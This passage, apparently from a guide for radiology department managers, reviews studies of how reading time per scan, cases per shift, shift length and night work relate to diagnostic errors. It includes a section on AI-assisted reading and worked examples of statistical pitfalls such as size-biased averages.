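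Nobody in the experiment preferred the higher speeds. The average preferred speed was 1.2 centimetres a second, and Plumb and colleagues advise against going above 1.5. Their result is better evidence about reading far too fast than about the smaller cuts in reading time that a manager is likely to consider.

### Slower readers and a 20-minute minimum

Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied the same type of scan in routine practice. They collected 5,191 examinations that seven specialist radiologists had read at two British hospitals, and checked which patients had a polyp or cancer confirmed by a later endoscopy or operation. Radiologists who spent longer than their colleagues on normal scans detected more of these confirmed polyps and cancers. A 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate.

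That 1% is probably a percentage point, given the type of regression used. The average normal scan took 17.4 minutes at one hospital and 34.6 at the other, so 16% more time is 2.8 or 5.5 minutes per scan. If the 1% is a percentage point and the extra time caused the extra finds, finding one more patient with a confirmed polyp per 100 scans would take 4.6 more hours of reading at the faster hospital and 9.2 at the slower one.

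However, the extra time may not have caused the extra finds. The comparison included only seven people, and a careful radiologist may be both slower and better, so giving others more time might not improve their results in the same way. Radiologists at the slower hospital took twice as long as those at the other hospital but had fewer confirmed finds (9.5% of scans against 12.2%). Obaro and colleagues compared each radiologist with others at the same hospital because the two sites had different software and working arrangements.

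Their measure of time was also rough. They took the gap between one signed report and the next as the reading time, and discarded gaps under 5 minutes or over an hour. Time spent on a phone call in the middle of a scan would therefore count as reading time.

The same data show a larger effect of reading order. Radiologists confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day, but in only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. The share of positive scans that proved correct on follow-up stayed at around 90%, so false alarms did not become more common. Haste can explain only part of the fall, because reading time per scan dropped from 19.9 to 16.4 minutes over the day at the faster hospital but stayed constant at the slower one. Tiredness is another possible explanation. Radiologists may also have read scans marked as urgent first, although both hospitals normally worked in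 date order.

Neither detection rate measures sensitivity, because not all patients with a clear scan had an endoscopy that could show what the radiologist had missed. A third of the patients with a positive scan also had no recorded follow-up test.

Obaro and colleagues proposed a minimum of 20 minutes per scan, with 30 minutes as the desirable standard for a normal scan, and no more than four scans without a break. (One of the printed key points has the inequality sign reversed, so it reads as advice not to take more than 20 minutes.) Their model session lasts four hours and has eight scans in two blocks, with a half-hour break between them, which leaves about 26 minutes per scan.

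The researchers chose 20 minutes because it was the average time for the day's first scan at the faster hospital. They did not find that detection gets worse below 20 minutes. The figure is a sensible guess at good practice, but it would be quite strict as a minimum for every scan, since many scans normally take less than the average time.

### The colonoscopy standard

Obaro and colleagues borrowed the idea of a minimum time from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Most of the inspection happens as the doctor pulls the tube out, so professional societies set a standard for the average withdrawal time in examinations that find nothing. They exclude examinations that find a polyp because the time spent removing it would raise the average.

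The original standard was six minutes. According to MDedge, a medical news site, doctors who took at least that long found adenomas, the most common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.3% of patients, against 11.8% for faster doctors. This comparison was again between different doctors. Randomised trials have since shown that longer withdrawal raises detection, which is partly why two American societies raised the standard to eight minutes in 2024 (Schoenfeld, 2024, *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*).

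One of the two, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE), was still teaching eight minutes in February 2026. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) instead asks for an average of at least six minutes and suggests aiming for nine.

The trials offer some support for protecting reading time, but colonoscopists can use extra minutes to wash the bowel wall and look behind its folds, whereas a radiologist can only search the same images again. The form of the standard, an average over normal examinations, would suit radiology better than the specific number of minutes. With an average, doctors can still finish an easy examination quickly, and a manager can see when someone's searching time has become too short across the whole list.

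### Why missed findings often come from slow cases

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's hospital in London. He took 57 scans and X-rays from two years of departmental meetings about missed findings. He matched each one with a comparison scan that had no known error and that the same person had read at about the same time of day, for the same part of the body and the same medical reason.

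The CT scans with a miss took 25.8 minutes on average, and the comparison scans took 25.0. For X-rays, the times were 1.2 minutes and 1.0. Lazic found no significant difference, but the study was too small to detect one of any ordinary size. His figures for 27 pairs of CT scans are compatible with scans with a miss having taken anywhere from 8 minutes less to nearly 10 minutes more than the comparison scans. X-rays with a miss could have taken about 45 seconds less than the comparison X-rays, which averaged one minute.

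A much larger comparison found a difference in the unexpected direction. Researchers at an academic medical centre matched 564 CT and MRI examinations that neuroradiologists had misread with 1,019 that the same radiologists had read correctly. The misread examinations had taken longer, 16.3 minutes on average against 14.8. After the researchers allowed for the number of examinations in the shift, weekend work and other circumstances, longer reading times still went with more errors, with an odds ratio of 1.18. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.)

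Hard cases take longer to read and also produce more errors, so the results don't show that these radiologists should have read faster. Matching two brain scans by type does not make them equally difficult, since a patient with a tumour and three previous operations needs more time than one with a headache. Interruptions can also link longer reading times to errors. The researchers measured reading time from the end of the previous report, so a phone call lengthens it and may also make the radiologist lose her place.

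An invented example shows how the difficulty of scans can completely hide the effect of hurrying. A radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 800 easy and 200 hard. She then reads 1,000 similar scans twice as fast, and her miss rate doubles for both easy and hard scans.

| | Usual speed | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scans: time each | 5 min | 2.5 min |
| Easy scans with a miss | 16 | 32 |
| Hard scans: time each | 15 min | 7.5 min |
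| Hard scans with a miss | 30 | 60 |
| Average time, scans with a miss | 11.5 min | 5.8 min |
| Average time, all other scans | 6.8 min | 3.3 min |

Hurrying caused 46 extra misses. Yet at either speed, the scans with a miss took longer to read than the rest. Lazic's study and the neuroradiology study both compared cases in this way. The comparison can help identify cases that need a second look, but a manager cannot use it to predict what will happen if everyone has to work faster.

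Comparing fast readers with slow readers has a different weakness, because the result may depend on who is in the group. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a review by two radiologists, Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, who found no credible link between a radiologist's speed and accuracy. They note that specialists may read familiar scans both faster and better. Similarly, the two most accurate IBM inspectors were the fastest. Obaro's seven radiologists showed the opposite pattern.

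Muroff and Berlin go too far when they conclude that speed does not influence accuracy. As they point out, most of the studies are small, and a small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. Also, as with factory inspectors, the accuracy of fast radiologists does not show that slower ones could read at the same pace without losing accuracy.

When a manager shortens the time budget, the same people read the same kind of case in less time. Only experiments that make this change, such as Sokolovskaya's and Plumb's, measure its effect, but they tested drastic changes. Suppose a department cut its abdominal CT time by a tenth, and major misses rose from 10% of scans to 13%. Researchers would need about 1,800 scans at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and Sokolovskaya had 60.

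### When extra time does not help

Slowing people down does not always reduce misses, even if hurrying increases them. The IBM inspectors stopped improving at one and a half times their normal time. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people who were made to respond more slowly missed about as many targets as before, in a visual search task unrelated to radiology in which targets were rare.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggest one reason people miss rare targets: they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so before they can stop themselves. In their experiments, many people who missed a target realized almost at once that they had seen it, and corrected the mistake when they could change their last answer. For a baggage screener who clears bags with a button, an undo key might therefore prevent more misses than another second per bag. It would help a radiologist less, because a radiologist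 dictates a report and can change it before signing.

A forced delay also doesn't guide where the reader looks. Someone who has already decided that a scan is normal may wait for the timer to run out.

Long searches can also do harm. Christensen and colleagues found that abnormalities trainee radiologists reported late in a search were more likely to be false alarms than real. In the limb X-ray experiment, readers who worked at double speed raised far fewer false alarms without missing more abnormalities. A long minimum time for simple X-rays could therefore send more healthy people for further tests while finding very few additional abnormalities.

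### Shorter reading times with AI assistance

Most recent studies of reading time have tested AI that assists the reader. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain. With AI, their average time fell from 179 seconds to 136, and their sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared stayed at 79%. Inexperienced readers gained the most in sensitivity, from 69% to 100%, but they also seem to have raised more false alarms. The share of healthy patients they cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

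Other groups saved time without becoming more accurate. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, with no significant change in accuracy. One reader went from 9 seconds to 3, while two others did not speed up. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a trial in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once alone and once with each of four commercial systems. They were faster with AI, but no more accurate.

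HealthDay's *FDA Plans to Use AI to Speed Up Drug and Food Safety* (2025) reports that radiologists using AI to draft their reports became 16% to 40% more efficient, with no effect on accuracy. If most of the time saved was in typing and dictation, they may have spent as long as before searching the images.

The readers in these studies sped up because the AI software made their work easier, as better lighting does for a factory inspector. The studies therefore don't show that radiologists can safely read faster without it. If a manager sees a 24% saving in reading time, as with the aneurysms, and cuts the time allowed per scan by 40%, radiologists will have to rush to make up the difference.

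Removing even the first 24% is safe only if accuracy holds up in daily use, which hospitals do not always check. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a hospital where AI for lung nodules shortened chest CT reporting enough to save the work of about half a full-time radiologist over 20,000 to 22,000 scans a year. The researchers left the question of whether the radiologists' accuracy had changed to future studies.

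### A starting time for each type of scan

These experiments do not establish a safe number of minutes, and a manager cannot simply use another hospital's average. The Monmouth radiologists took about 10 minutes to read an abdominal CT scan, while Lazic's colleagues in London took 25 minutes per scan for a mix of CT scans. The difference may come from the patients, the interruptions or when each group started and stopped timing.

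A better starting point is the time a department's own readers take when nobody is hurrying them, measured separately for each type of scan. Time per image is a poor measure because a technician can turn the same CT data into slices 5 mm or 1 mm thick, and the thinner slices produce five times as many images without taking five times as long to read.

Normal and abnormal scans need separate averages because the proportion of each varies from list to list. Suppose a normal scan takes 9 minutes and an abnormal one takes 13. The average is 10.3 minutes if a third of the scans are abnormal, and 11.7 if two thirds are. A manager who uses the first average to schedule the second list unintentionally allows 11% less time per scan than the list needs.

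The case for protecting reading time is strongest for CT. One experiment suggests that reading faster is safer for limb X-rays, but they take so little time that there is very little to save. At the London hospital's speed of about a minute per X-ray, a radiologist would have to halve her time on ten X-rays to save the five minutes that Sokolovskaya's radiologists saved on a single abdominal scan.

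## Choosing the number of cases per shift

A radiologist who has ten minutes for every abdominal CT scan may still have too many scans in a day. To set a volume cap, a manager needs to know whether the risk of an error in each case rises with the number of cases in the shift. Several of the large studies that seem to show such a rise compare shifts with and without an error, but a shift with more cases is more likely to contain an error even if the risk per case stays the same.

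### Why errors cluster on big shifts

The largest study comes from a US teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans that hospitals send them electronically. Among 2,922,377 examinations, second readers and internal checks in 2015 found 4,294 major discrepancies, or about one in 680. A major discrepancy is a difference between the first report and a later review that could change the patient's care. The average shift had 67.60 examinations, with a standard deviation of 60.24, while shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 118.96. The researchers concluded that high volumes go with more major discrepancies. Busier shifts were more likely to have one, but the rate per examination may not have been higher.

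Suppose a department has 100 shifts of 20 cases and 100 shifts of 100 cases, and its radiologists make an error in one case in 1,000 however busy they are. The small shifts contain 2,000 cases and 2 errors, and the large ones contain 10,000 cases and 10 errors. The average shift has 60 cases, but the average shift size across the 12 errors is about 87, even though the radiologists are just as accurate on busy days. This is a size-biased average, in which large shifts count for more because they contain more cases and therefore more errors.

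A shift of n cases has n chances of an error, so the size-biased average is the sum of n² over all shifts divided by the sum of n. This simplifies to:

size-biased average = mean + variance/mean

In the example, every shift is 40 cases away from the mean, so the variance is 1,600 and the formula gives 60 + 1,600/60, or about 87.

The same formula applies to the academic neuroradiology department in *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023). The study compared the shifts that produced 654 reports with an error from 2014 to 2020 with error-free shifts. The expected averages below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations; neither study reported them.

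| Examinations per shift | Teleradiology practice | Neuroradiology department |
|---|---|---|
| Average for comparison | 67.60 (all shifts) | 34.09 (error-free shifts) |
| Standard deviation | 60.24 | 18.60 |
| Expected on shifts with an error, if every case carried the same risk | 121.3 | 44.2 |
| Observed on shifts with an error | 118.96 | 46.58 |

At the teleradiology practice, shifts with an error averaged slightly fewer cases than expected if the risk per case were the same on every shift. (If a shift with several errors counts only once, the expected average drops to about 117 cases, assuming that shift sizes follow a common type of skewed distribution.) The difference in volume is therefore no sign that each case became riskier on busy shifts. If the risk per case had risen in proportion to shift size, the average would have been about 175 cases.

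Workload may still have had some effect. Radiologists can read several X-rays in the time that one MRI takes, so the shifts with the most cases may have consisted mostly of quick, simple examinations. If radiologists normally make fewer errors on these, an equal error rate on big and small shifts could hide extra errors due to workload.

In the neuroradiology department, size bias explains about 10 of the 12.5 examinations that separate shifts with errors from shifts without them. It probably explains more, because the formula should use the average over all shifts, and including the shifts with errors would raise the expected average for those shifts to about 45.5. The observed average has a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, so the remaining difference could be chance.

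This arithmetic can be checked against the same researchers' case-control study of misread brain and spine scans. Its comparison cases were individual examinations, so they also came disproportionately from big shifts. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, the correctly read examinations came from shifts averaging 45.4 examinations, close to what the formula predicts, and the misread ones from shifts averaging 50. In a fair comparison, the gap is therefore fewer than 5 examinations rather than 12.5.

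### Errors per 1,000 examinations

Dividing errors by cases avoids the problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues did this with the same department's records in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024). They found 643 errors by 16 neuroradiologists, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations. They excluded shifts of 10 or fewer examinations and grouped the rest in several ways, two of which appear below.

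| Three groups: examinations in the shift | Errors per 1,000 | Four groups: examinations in the shift | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 | 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | | 91 or more | 2.07 |

The rate roughly doubles from the smallest shifts to the larger ones. It falls again above 90 cases, but this could be chance because few shifts were that large.

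Two percentages in the paper overstate the result. The rate of 3.03 is 126% higher than 1.34, not 226%. The paper also suggests that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could cut errors by 57%, but a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%. The 57% is the share of errors that would remain.

Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift, but their data do not show that anything changes at the 20th or the 27th. They tried every possible set of cut-offs, in steps of one, four or ten examinations, and kept the set that separated the groups most sharply. Choosing cut-offs this way makes the groups look more different than they are, because some of the separation is due to chance. The lowest cut-off also moved from 26 to 19 to 24 as the number of groups changed, and the difference between 1.34 and 1.88 was not statistically significant.

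The higher error rate on larger shifts is compatible with the small gap in average shift size that size bias left unexplained. Using a single cut-off, the researchers found a rate of 1.59 on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on larger ones, an increase of about 60%. But only about 22% of examinations came from the smaller shifts, so their lower risk would raise the average size of a shift with an error by only about two examinations, roughly what the department's figures show. Comparing average shift sizes can therefore hide a real effect as well as suggest a false one.

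It is less certain that the extra cases caused the extra errors. Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans. They suspect that busy shifts had more simple ones, such as normal head CTs, in which case the true effect of volume would be larger than the effect shown in the table. They also did not adjust for the length of the shift, which ranged from six hours in the evening to as many as twelve at weekends, so thirty scans could mean five an hour or two and a half. Trainees dictated about 40% of the reports, so a neuroradiologist with a high count may not have read every scan from scratch.

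Most errors also never reached the department's records. The paper cites studies in which radiologists made major errors in 2% to 6% of reports. If that rate applied here, the department found only 4% to 12% of its major errors. It found some when radiologists corrected old reports, and others when they reviewed three randomly chosen scans on each clinical shift. Patients in hospital often have another scan within days, so a second radiologist may notice what the first one missed. If busy shifts included more of these patients, errors from those shifts would have been easier to find but not necessarily more common.

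A department that does not know what share of its errors it finds cannot tell how many extra shifts a cap would require for each error prevented. Suppose a department reads 1,000 scans in 25 shifts of 40, and a cap of 25 scans per shift raises the number of shifts to 40. If the rate of recorded errors fell from 2.60 to 1.88 per 1,000 scans, the 15 extra shifts would prevent 0.72 recorded errors, or about one for every 21 extra shifts. If the records contained only a tenth of all errors, the same cap would prevent about one error for every two extra shifts.

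### Faster reading or longer hours

Size bias affects every type of error in the same way. If volume raised the risk of missed findings and of misinterpretations equally, both would come from shifts of the same average size. In the 2023 paper by Ivanovic and colleagues, they did not. Errors of perception, in which the radiologist failed to see the abnormality, came from shifts averaging 49.50 examinations, and errors of interpretation from shifts averaging 43.26. (The paper's figures do not quite fit together. It classes 84% of errors as perceptual, which would make the average for all errors about 48.5, not 46.58.)

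In *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern at another academic centre. They studied 254 errors and had shift details for 217 of them. Radiologists averaged 42.5 cases per shift and 6.01 cases an hour on shifts with a missed finding, against 36.7 and 5.03 on shifts with a misinterpretation. The two kinds of shift were about the same length, at 7.3 and 7.6 hours respectively, so the extra cases came from faster reading.

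That would be a reason to protect the time per case first and use a volume cap as a backup. But the type of scan may explain part of the pattern. Errors on CT were more likely to be missed findings than errors on MRI, and radiologists usually read CT faster. A day with many CT scans would therefore have a faster pace and a higher share of missed findings among its errors, even if speed did not cause them. Patel and colleagues also had no correctly read scans for comparison, so they could not tell whether fast shifts had more missed findings or only fewer misinterpretations.

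Another way to study workload is to compare radiologists with themselves. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors* describes how Kasalak and colleagues measured the radiologist's workload on the day of each of 49 CT errors. They used relative value units, which give a complex scan more weight than a simple one. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the researchers advise radiologists to be careful when their caseload exceeds their normal daily output.

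This design removes differences between fast and slow radiologists, but not size bias. Suppose a radiologist's daily workload has a standard deviation of 40% of her mean. If every case carries the same risk of error, her errors will fall on days that are on average 16% busier than her mean. With a standard deviation of 50%, those days will be 25% busier. A study of this type shows extra risk only if the error days are busier by more than this.

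### Counting errors by the hour

The teleradiology researchers also found more errors late in shifts than early, with a peak between the tenth and twelfth hours. The study's abstract gives the number of errors at different times, but not the number per case read. If most patients arrive in the second half of a shift, errors will peak then even if the error rate is constant.

One argument for shorter shifts is that they end before the tenth hour, which leaves fewer cases in which an error could occur. But the reported error times look odd, with a mean of 8.97 hours into the shift and a median of 10. With a steady pace and a constant risk, the average error in a ten-hour shift would come after five hours. Either errors were extraordinarily concentrated at the end of the shift, or the figures may describe how long the shifts were.

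*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors as a share of cases. At a hospital trust in Nottingham, consultants checked 993 overnight scans that trainee radiologists had reported, and disagreed with the trainee on 144 (14.5%). The most disagreements, 20, came between 11 pm and midnight, but this was also the busiest hour, with 135 scans, so its rate was 14.8%. The rate did not differ significantly between hours.

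Three weeks of scans are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The disagreement rate was 15.7% in the six busiest hours combined and 12.3% in the other seven, a difference that could easily be chance. For disagreements serious enough to affect treatment, the rates were 6.3% and 4.5%. Of the 56 serious disagreements, 45 were missed findings.

*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and second parts of 37 emergency shifts in Shanghai. Senior radiologists reviewed all 8,338 reports by junior colleagues and made clinically important changes to 23% of them.

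| Part of the shift | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, first three hours | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, last five hours | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, first six hours | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, last six hours | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Within each shift, the correction rate fell along with the number of reports per hour. Fatigue alone would produce the opposite, and Wu and colleagues think the lighter load contributed to the fall at night. The load cannot be the whole explanation, because the pace was practically the same at the start of the day and night shifts, but the correction rates differed by six percentage points. Corrections also depend on the senior radiologist, who may catch fewer mistakes at five in the morning than at nine.

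A count for the whole department can be misleading in another way. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, Brown, Burck and Neep (2024) studied radiographers in an Australian emergency department, who took X-rays and flagged fractures and a few other problems before a radiologist reported on the images. They compared the average number of X-ray examinations at each hour of the day with the accuracy of 1,152 of these preliminary evaluations. They found no significant trend, although accuracy was always below 85% at hours that averaged more than seven examinations.

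That threshold is not a good basis for a cap. The accuracy score counted a missing opinion as a failure, so a radiographer who was too busy to write one lowered the score without missing a finding. If missing opinions are left out, the hourly results give a sensitivity of 75% overnight, 76% in the day and 74% in the evening. The number of examinations rose by almost half from night to day, and again from day to evening, but the number of radiographers rose from one to two to three. On average, radiographers were therefore no busier in the evening than in the day, and less busy in both than the one working alone at night.

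### Practice over a year

A high yearly total differs from a busy day because reading many cases over a year may improve a reader's skill. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes set minimum volumes to keep readers in practice. England requires 5,000 mammograms a year, while the United States requires 960 over two years.

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) analysed three years of English records covering 759 readers and 6.1 million women. Readers who examined 2,000 women's mammograms a year recalled 58 of every 1,000 women for more tests, compared with 53 for those who examined 5,000, 45 for 10,000 and 38 for 15,000. Cancer detection stayed at about 7.6 per 1,000, so the highest-volume readers spared about 20 women in every 1,000 an unnecessary recall compared with the lowest-volume readers.

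The English study did not follow up interval cancers, so it could not measure sensitivity directly. It counted the cancers that the first reader missed and the second reader caught. These fell from 0.97 per 1,000 women for first readers who read 2,000 mammograms a year to 0.46 for those who read 15,000. This suggests that high-volume readers miss fewer cancers, but second readers in many centres could see the first reader's opinion, and they might have been less likely to challenge a busy colleague they trusted.

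In Norway, Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues compared 121 radiologists' readings of mammograms with records of cancers diagnosed later. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* reports that sensitivity rose from 87% at 100 mammograms a year to 89% at 4,000 and 90% at 10,000. False alarms fell from 5.3% of examinations to 3.6% over the same range. Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations declined from 4.7 at 10,000 mammograms a year to 3.9 at 18,000. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging* suggests that fatigue and time pressure could explain a decline in performance at such high volumes.

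The upper end of the Norwegian range is weak evidence for a yearly maximum. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm point out in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (2019) that only a few radiologists read more than 10,000 a year, and that cancers are so rare in screening that most studies have little power to detect a change in sensitivity. The English readers showed no such decline up to 15,000 a year.

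The benefit of practice is clearer for false alarms than for missed cancers. American researchers compared the yearly reading volume of 120 radiologists with their performance in the following year, so that performance could not influence volume. Sensitivity averaged 85.2% and did not differ significantly with volume, but radiologists with the lowest volumes raised more false alarms. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* lists eight studies that found no association between sensitivity and yearly volume, five that found a positive one and one that found a curved relationship.

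A service may give more mammograms to readers who are already good, so part of the benefit may not come from practice. The English study had no data on years of experience and could not rule this out.

Practice also seems to have diminishing returns. *Optimising radiologist performance in cancer detection on mammograms* (Wells, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly reading hours with scores on 871 completed test sets. Scores rose with hours until they levelled off at 20 to 30 hours a week for radiologists in Australia's screening programme, 10 to 20 for other radiologists and 5 to 10 for trainees. The result does not show whether longer hours are safe, because test sets measure skill rather than how well someone reads at the end of a busy day.

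Findings based on yearly reading totals do not justify bigger shifts, because the totals do not show how many cases were read per shift. A reader can reach 10,000 mammograms a year by reading 50 on each of 200 days or 200 on each of 50 days.

### Setting a volume cap

The simplest cap is the available reading time divided by the time per case. A manager who sets a lower cap is assuming that reading more cases leads to more errors even when the pace stays the same. The neuroradiology error rates are the best evidence for this. Obaro's finding that radiologists confirmed fewer polyps and cancers in later scans of the day also suggests it.

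A manager should be careful about copying the limit of 19 to 26 examinations. Ivanovic and colleagues counted a brain MRI and a scan of the brain's arteries as two examinations even when the patient had them together, so a hospital that counts them as one would need a lower limit for the same work. They also studied only specialists reading CT and MRI. Murphy, in *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*, reports that the researchers' own department was considering a daily limit of 40 once it was fully staffed, well above the limit they later recommended.

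When the mix of scans varies, a cap on minutes or relative value units works better than a cap on the number of cases. Thirty scans at 6 minutes each take three hours, and thirty at 15 minutes each take seven and a half. A cap of 30 cases would allow both and give radiologists a reason to pick the quick scans and leave the slow ones to colleagues.

A department may be able to get some of the benefit without extra staff. The one that Ivanovic and colleagues studied began by reducing its most extreme shifts rather than adding new ones. Suppose one radiologist reads 20 scans a day and another reads 80. At the error rates for shifts of those sizes, they would have about 27 recorded errors over 100 days. If each read 50 scans a day instead, they would have about 24. That is 11% fewer errors for the same number of scans and shifts, provided that volume causes the difference in rates.

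For part-time screeners, a cap on cases per session can conflict with the need for practice. A reader who reads 100 mammograms a session reaches 5,000 a year in 50 sessions. If a manager lowers the cap to 50, the reader needs 100 sessions, and a doctor who screens one day a week will not reach 5,000.

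## Choosing shift length and breaks

A radiologist who stays under her volume cap may still be reading scans in the eleventh hour of a shift, at five in the morning, or after three hours without a break. People call all of these fatigue, but a manager would address them differently, by shortening the shift, moving reading to the daytime, or adding breaks. There is fairly good evidence that errors rise at night and at the end of very long shifts. The evidence for a break every half hour is much weaker, at least for people who set their own pace.

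### Before and after a day's work

*Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010) compared the accuracy of 20 radiologists and 20 residents (trainee radiologists) before and after a day of reading. Both times, they read the same 60 bone examinations, half of which showed a fracture. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random examination with a fracture as more suspicious than a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. The average fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it.

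In the standard model of such ratings (two bell curves of equal width), a reader who raised false alarms on 10% of normal examinations would detect 66% of the fractures before work and 58% after it. The fractures ranged from moderately to very subtle, so the loss on obvious ones would probably be smaller. The result is only just statistically significant. In AuntMinnie's *Long shifts may reduce radiologists ability to focus* (2010), the researchers say that 40 readers were barely enough to detect the difference. The readers worked for about eight hours on average. The researchers suspect that longer days would do more harm but did not test any.

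Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, repeated the comparison with 22 radiologists and 22 residents, who looked for lung nodules in 100 short CT sequences. Accuracy again fell after work, from 0.86 to 0.83 in the preliminary results from 40 readers in *Is diagnostic accuracy for detecting pulmonary nodules in chest CT reduced*. However, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, report that only the residents got worse, from 79% to 75%. The sequences also played at a fixed speed, so tired readers could not recheck a doubtful slice as they would at work.

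Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a third experiment, in which 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures on CT about as well as 20 rested readers from earlier studies (0.945 against 0.944). Because the two groups were different people, the comparison is weaker than testing the same readers in both conditions.

A manager could reasonably use these experiments to schedule difficult scans early and to check more closely the reports residents write late in the day. The experiments are not a strong reason to send experienced radiologists home after eight hours.

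### The last two hours of a 12-hour night

*Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* (Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues, 2013) covers longer shifts in real work. Senior radiologists reviewed 8,062 reports that residents had written on 12-hour overnight shifts and found 79 major discrepancies. The counts below come from the paper's percentages, which leave out about 100 of the reports.

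| Hours into the shift | Reports | Major discrepancies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 560 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2–4 | 1,223 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 4–6 | 1,798 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6–8 | 1,583 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 8–10 | 1,610 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 10–12 | 1,185 | 23 | 1.9% |

The rate stayed below about 1% for ten hours and then more than doubled. A different mix of scans explains part of the jump. Adjusting for the type of scan and other circumstances lowers the odds ratio for the last two hours from about 2.4 to 1.94, with a wide confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.21. The number of examinations in the shift made no difference.

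This is better evidence than the teleradiology practice's peak in errors after the tenth hour, because it measures errors per report. But the eleventh and twelfth hours of these shifts always came at the end of the night, so Ruutiainen and colleagues could not tell whether the residents had worked too long or their body clocks were at a low point.

The cause of the extra errors matters to a manager considering ending the shift after ten hours. At their earlier error rate, the residents would have made about 14 fewer major discrepancies in the six months of the study. With one resident working each night, a colleague would have had to cover about 360 hours to prevent them, or about 26 hours per discrepancy. If the cause was the time of night, a colleague who had also been up all night would have prevented few of these discrepancies.

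### Reading at night

Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020), in *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, compared the day and night error rates of the same 32 Mayo Clinic fellows, who had finished their residency and were training in a specialty. Senior colleagues checked 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that the fellows had read outside normal hours. They found errors that affected care in 44 of 2,195 daytime scans (2.0%) and 240 of 7,895 night scans (3.0%).

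The fellows had at least 11 hours off before each shift and worked no more than five in a row. *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* (Radiology Business) reports that they had less work per hour at night, so a faster pace does not explain the extra errors.

Of the 32 fellows, 22 had higher error rates at night than during the day. A manager can't conclude from this that the other 10 are suited to night work, because the average fellow read only 69 daytime scans and made 1.4 errors on them. One error more or fewer would change the comparison for many fellows.

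Much of the difference between day and night came from the later hours. The rate was 2.5% in the first half of the night and 3.7% in the second half. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) reports 1.1% and 2.6% for the two halves of the day shift, though that difference was not statistically significant. The fellows did about as well early in the night as late in the day, which suggests that hours worked matter as well as time of day. They may also have rushed to finish before handing over.

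A much larger teleradiology study found a similar relative rise for complex scans. Pearson reports in *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* that Indiana University researchers compared first and final readings of 5.9 million examinations. The rate of major discrepancies for advanced imaging was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common examinations, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight.

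Major discrepancies in advanced imaging were about 50% more common overnight than during the day, as errors were for the Mayo fellows. But this meant only one extra major discrepancy per 1,250 scans, compared with one extra error per 100 at the Mayo Clinic. The Mayo figure may be higher because specialists there checked every scan for errors. Neither study could fully account for differences between patients, and people who need a complex scan overnight may be sicker and harder to diagnose. The Indiana researchers advise leaving advanced scans until the day when possible, which is sensible for patients who can wait.

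Smaller studies have found no effect of time of day. The Nottingham study by Dean and colleagues was too small to rule out a rise in errors like the Mayo Clinic's. Their two-year follow-up found no documented harm to patients, which they attribute to the consultants' review each morning. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* also found no significant rise in errors on plain X-rays during evening or night shifts.

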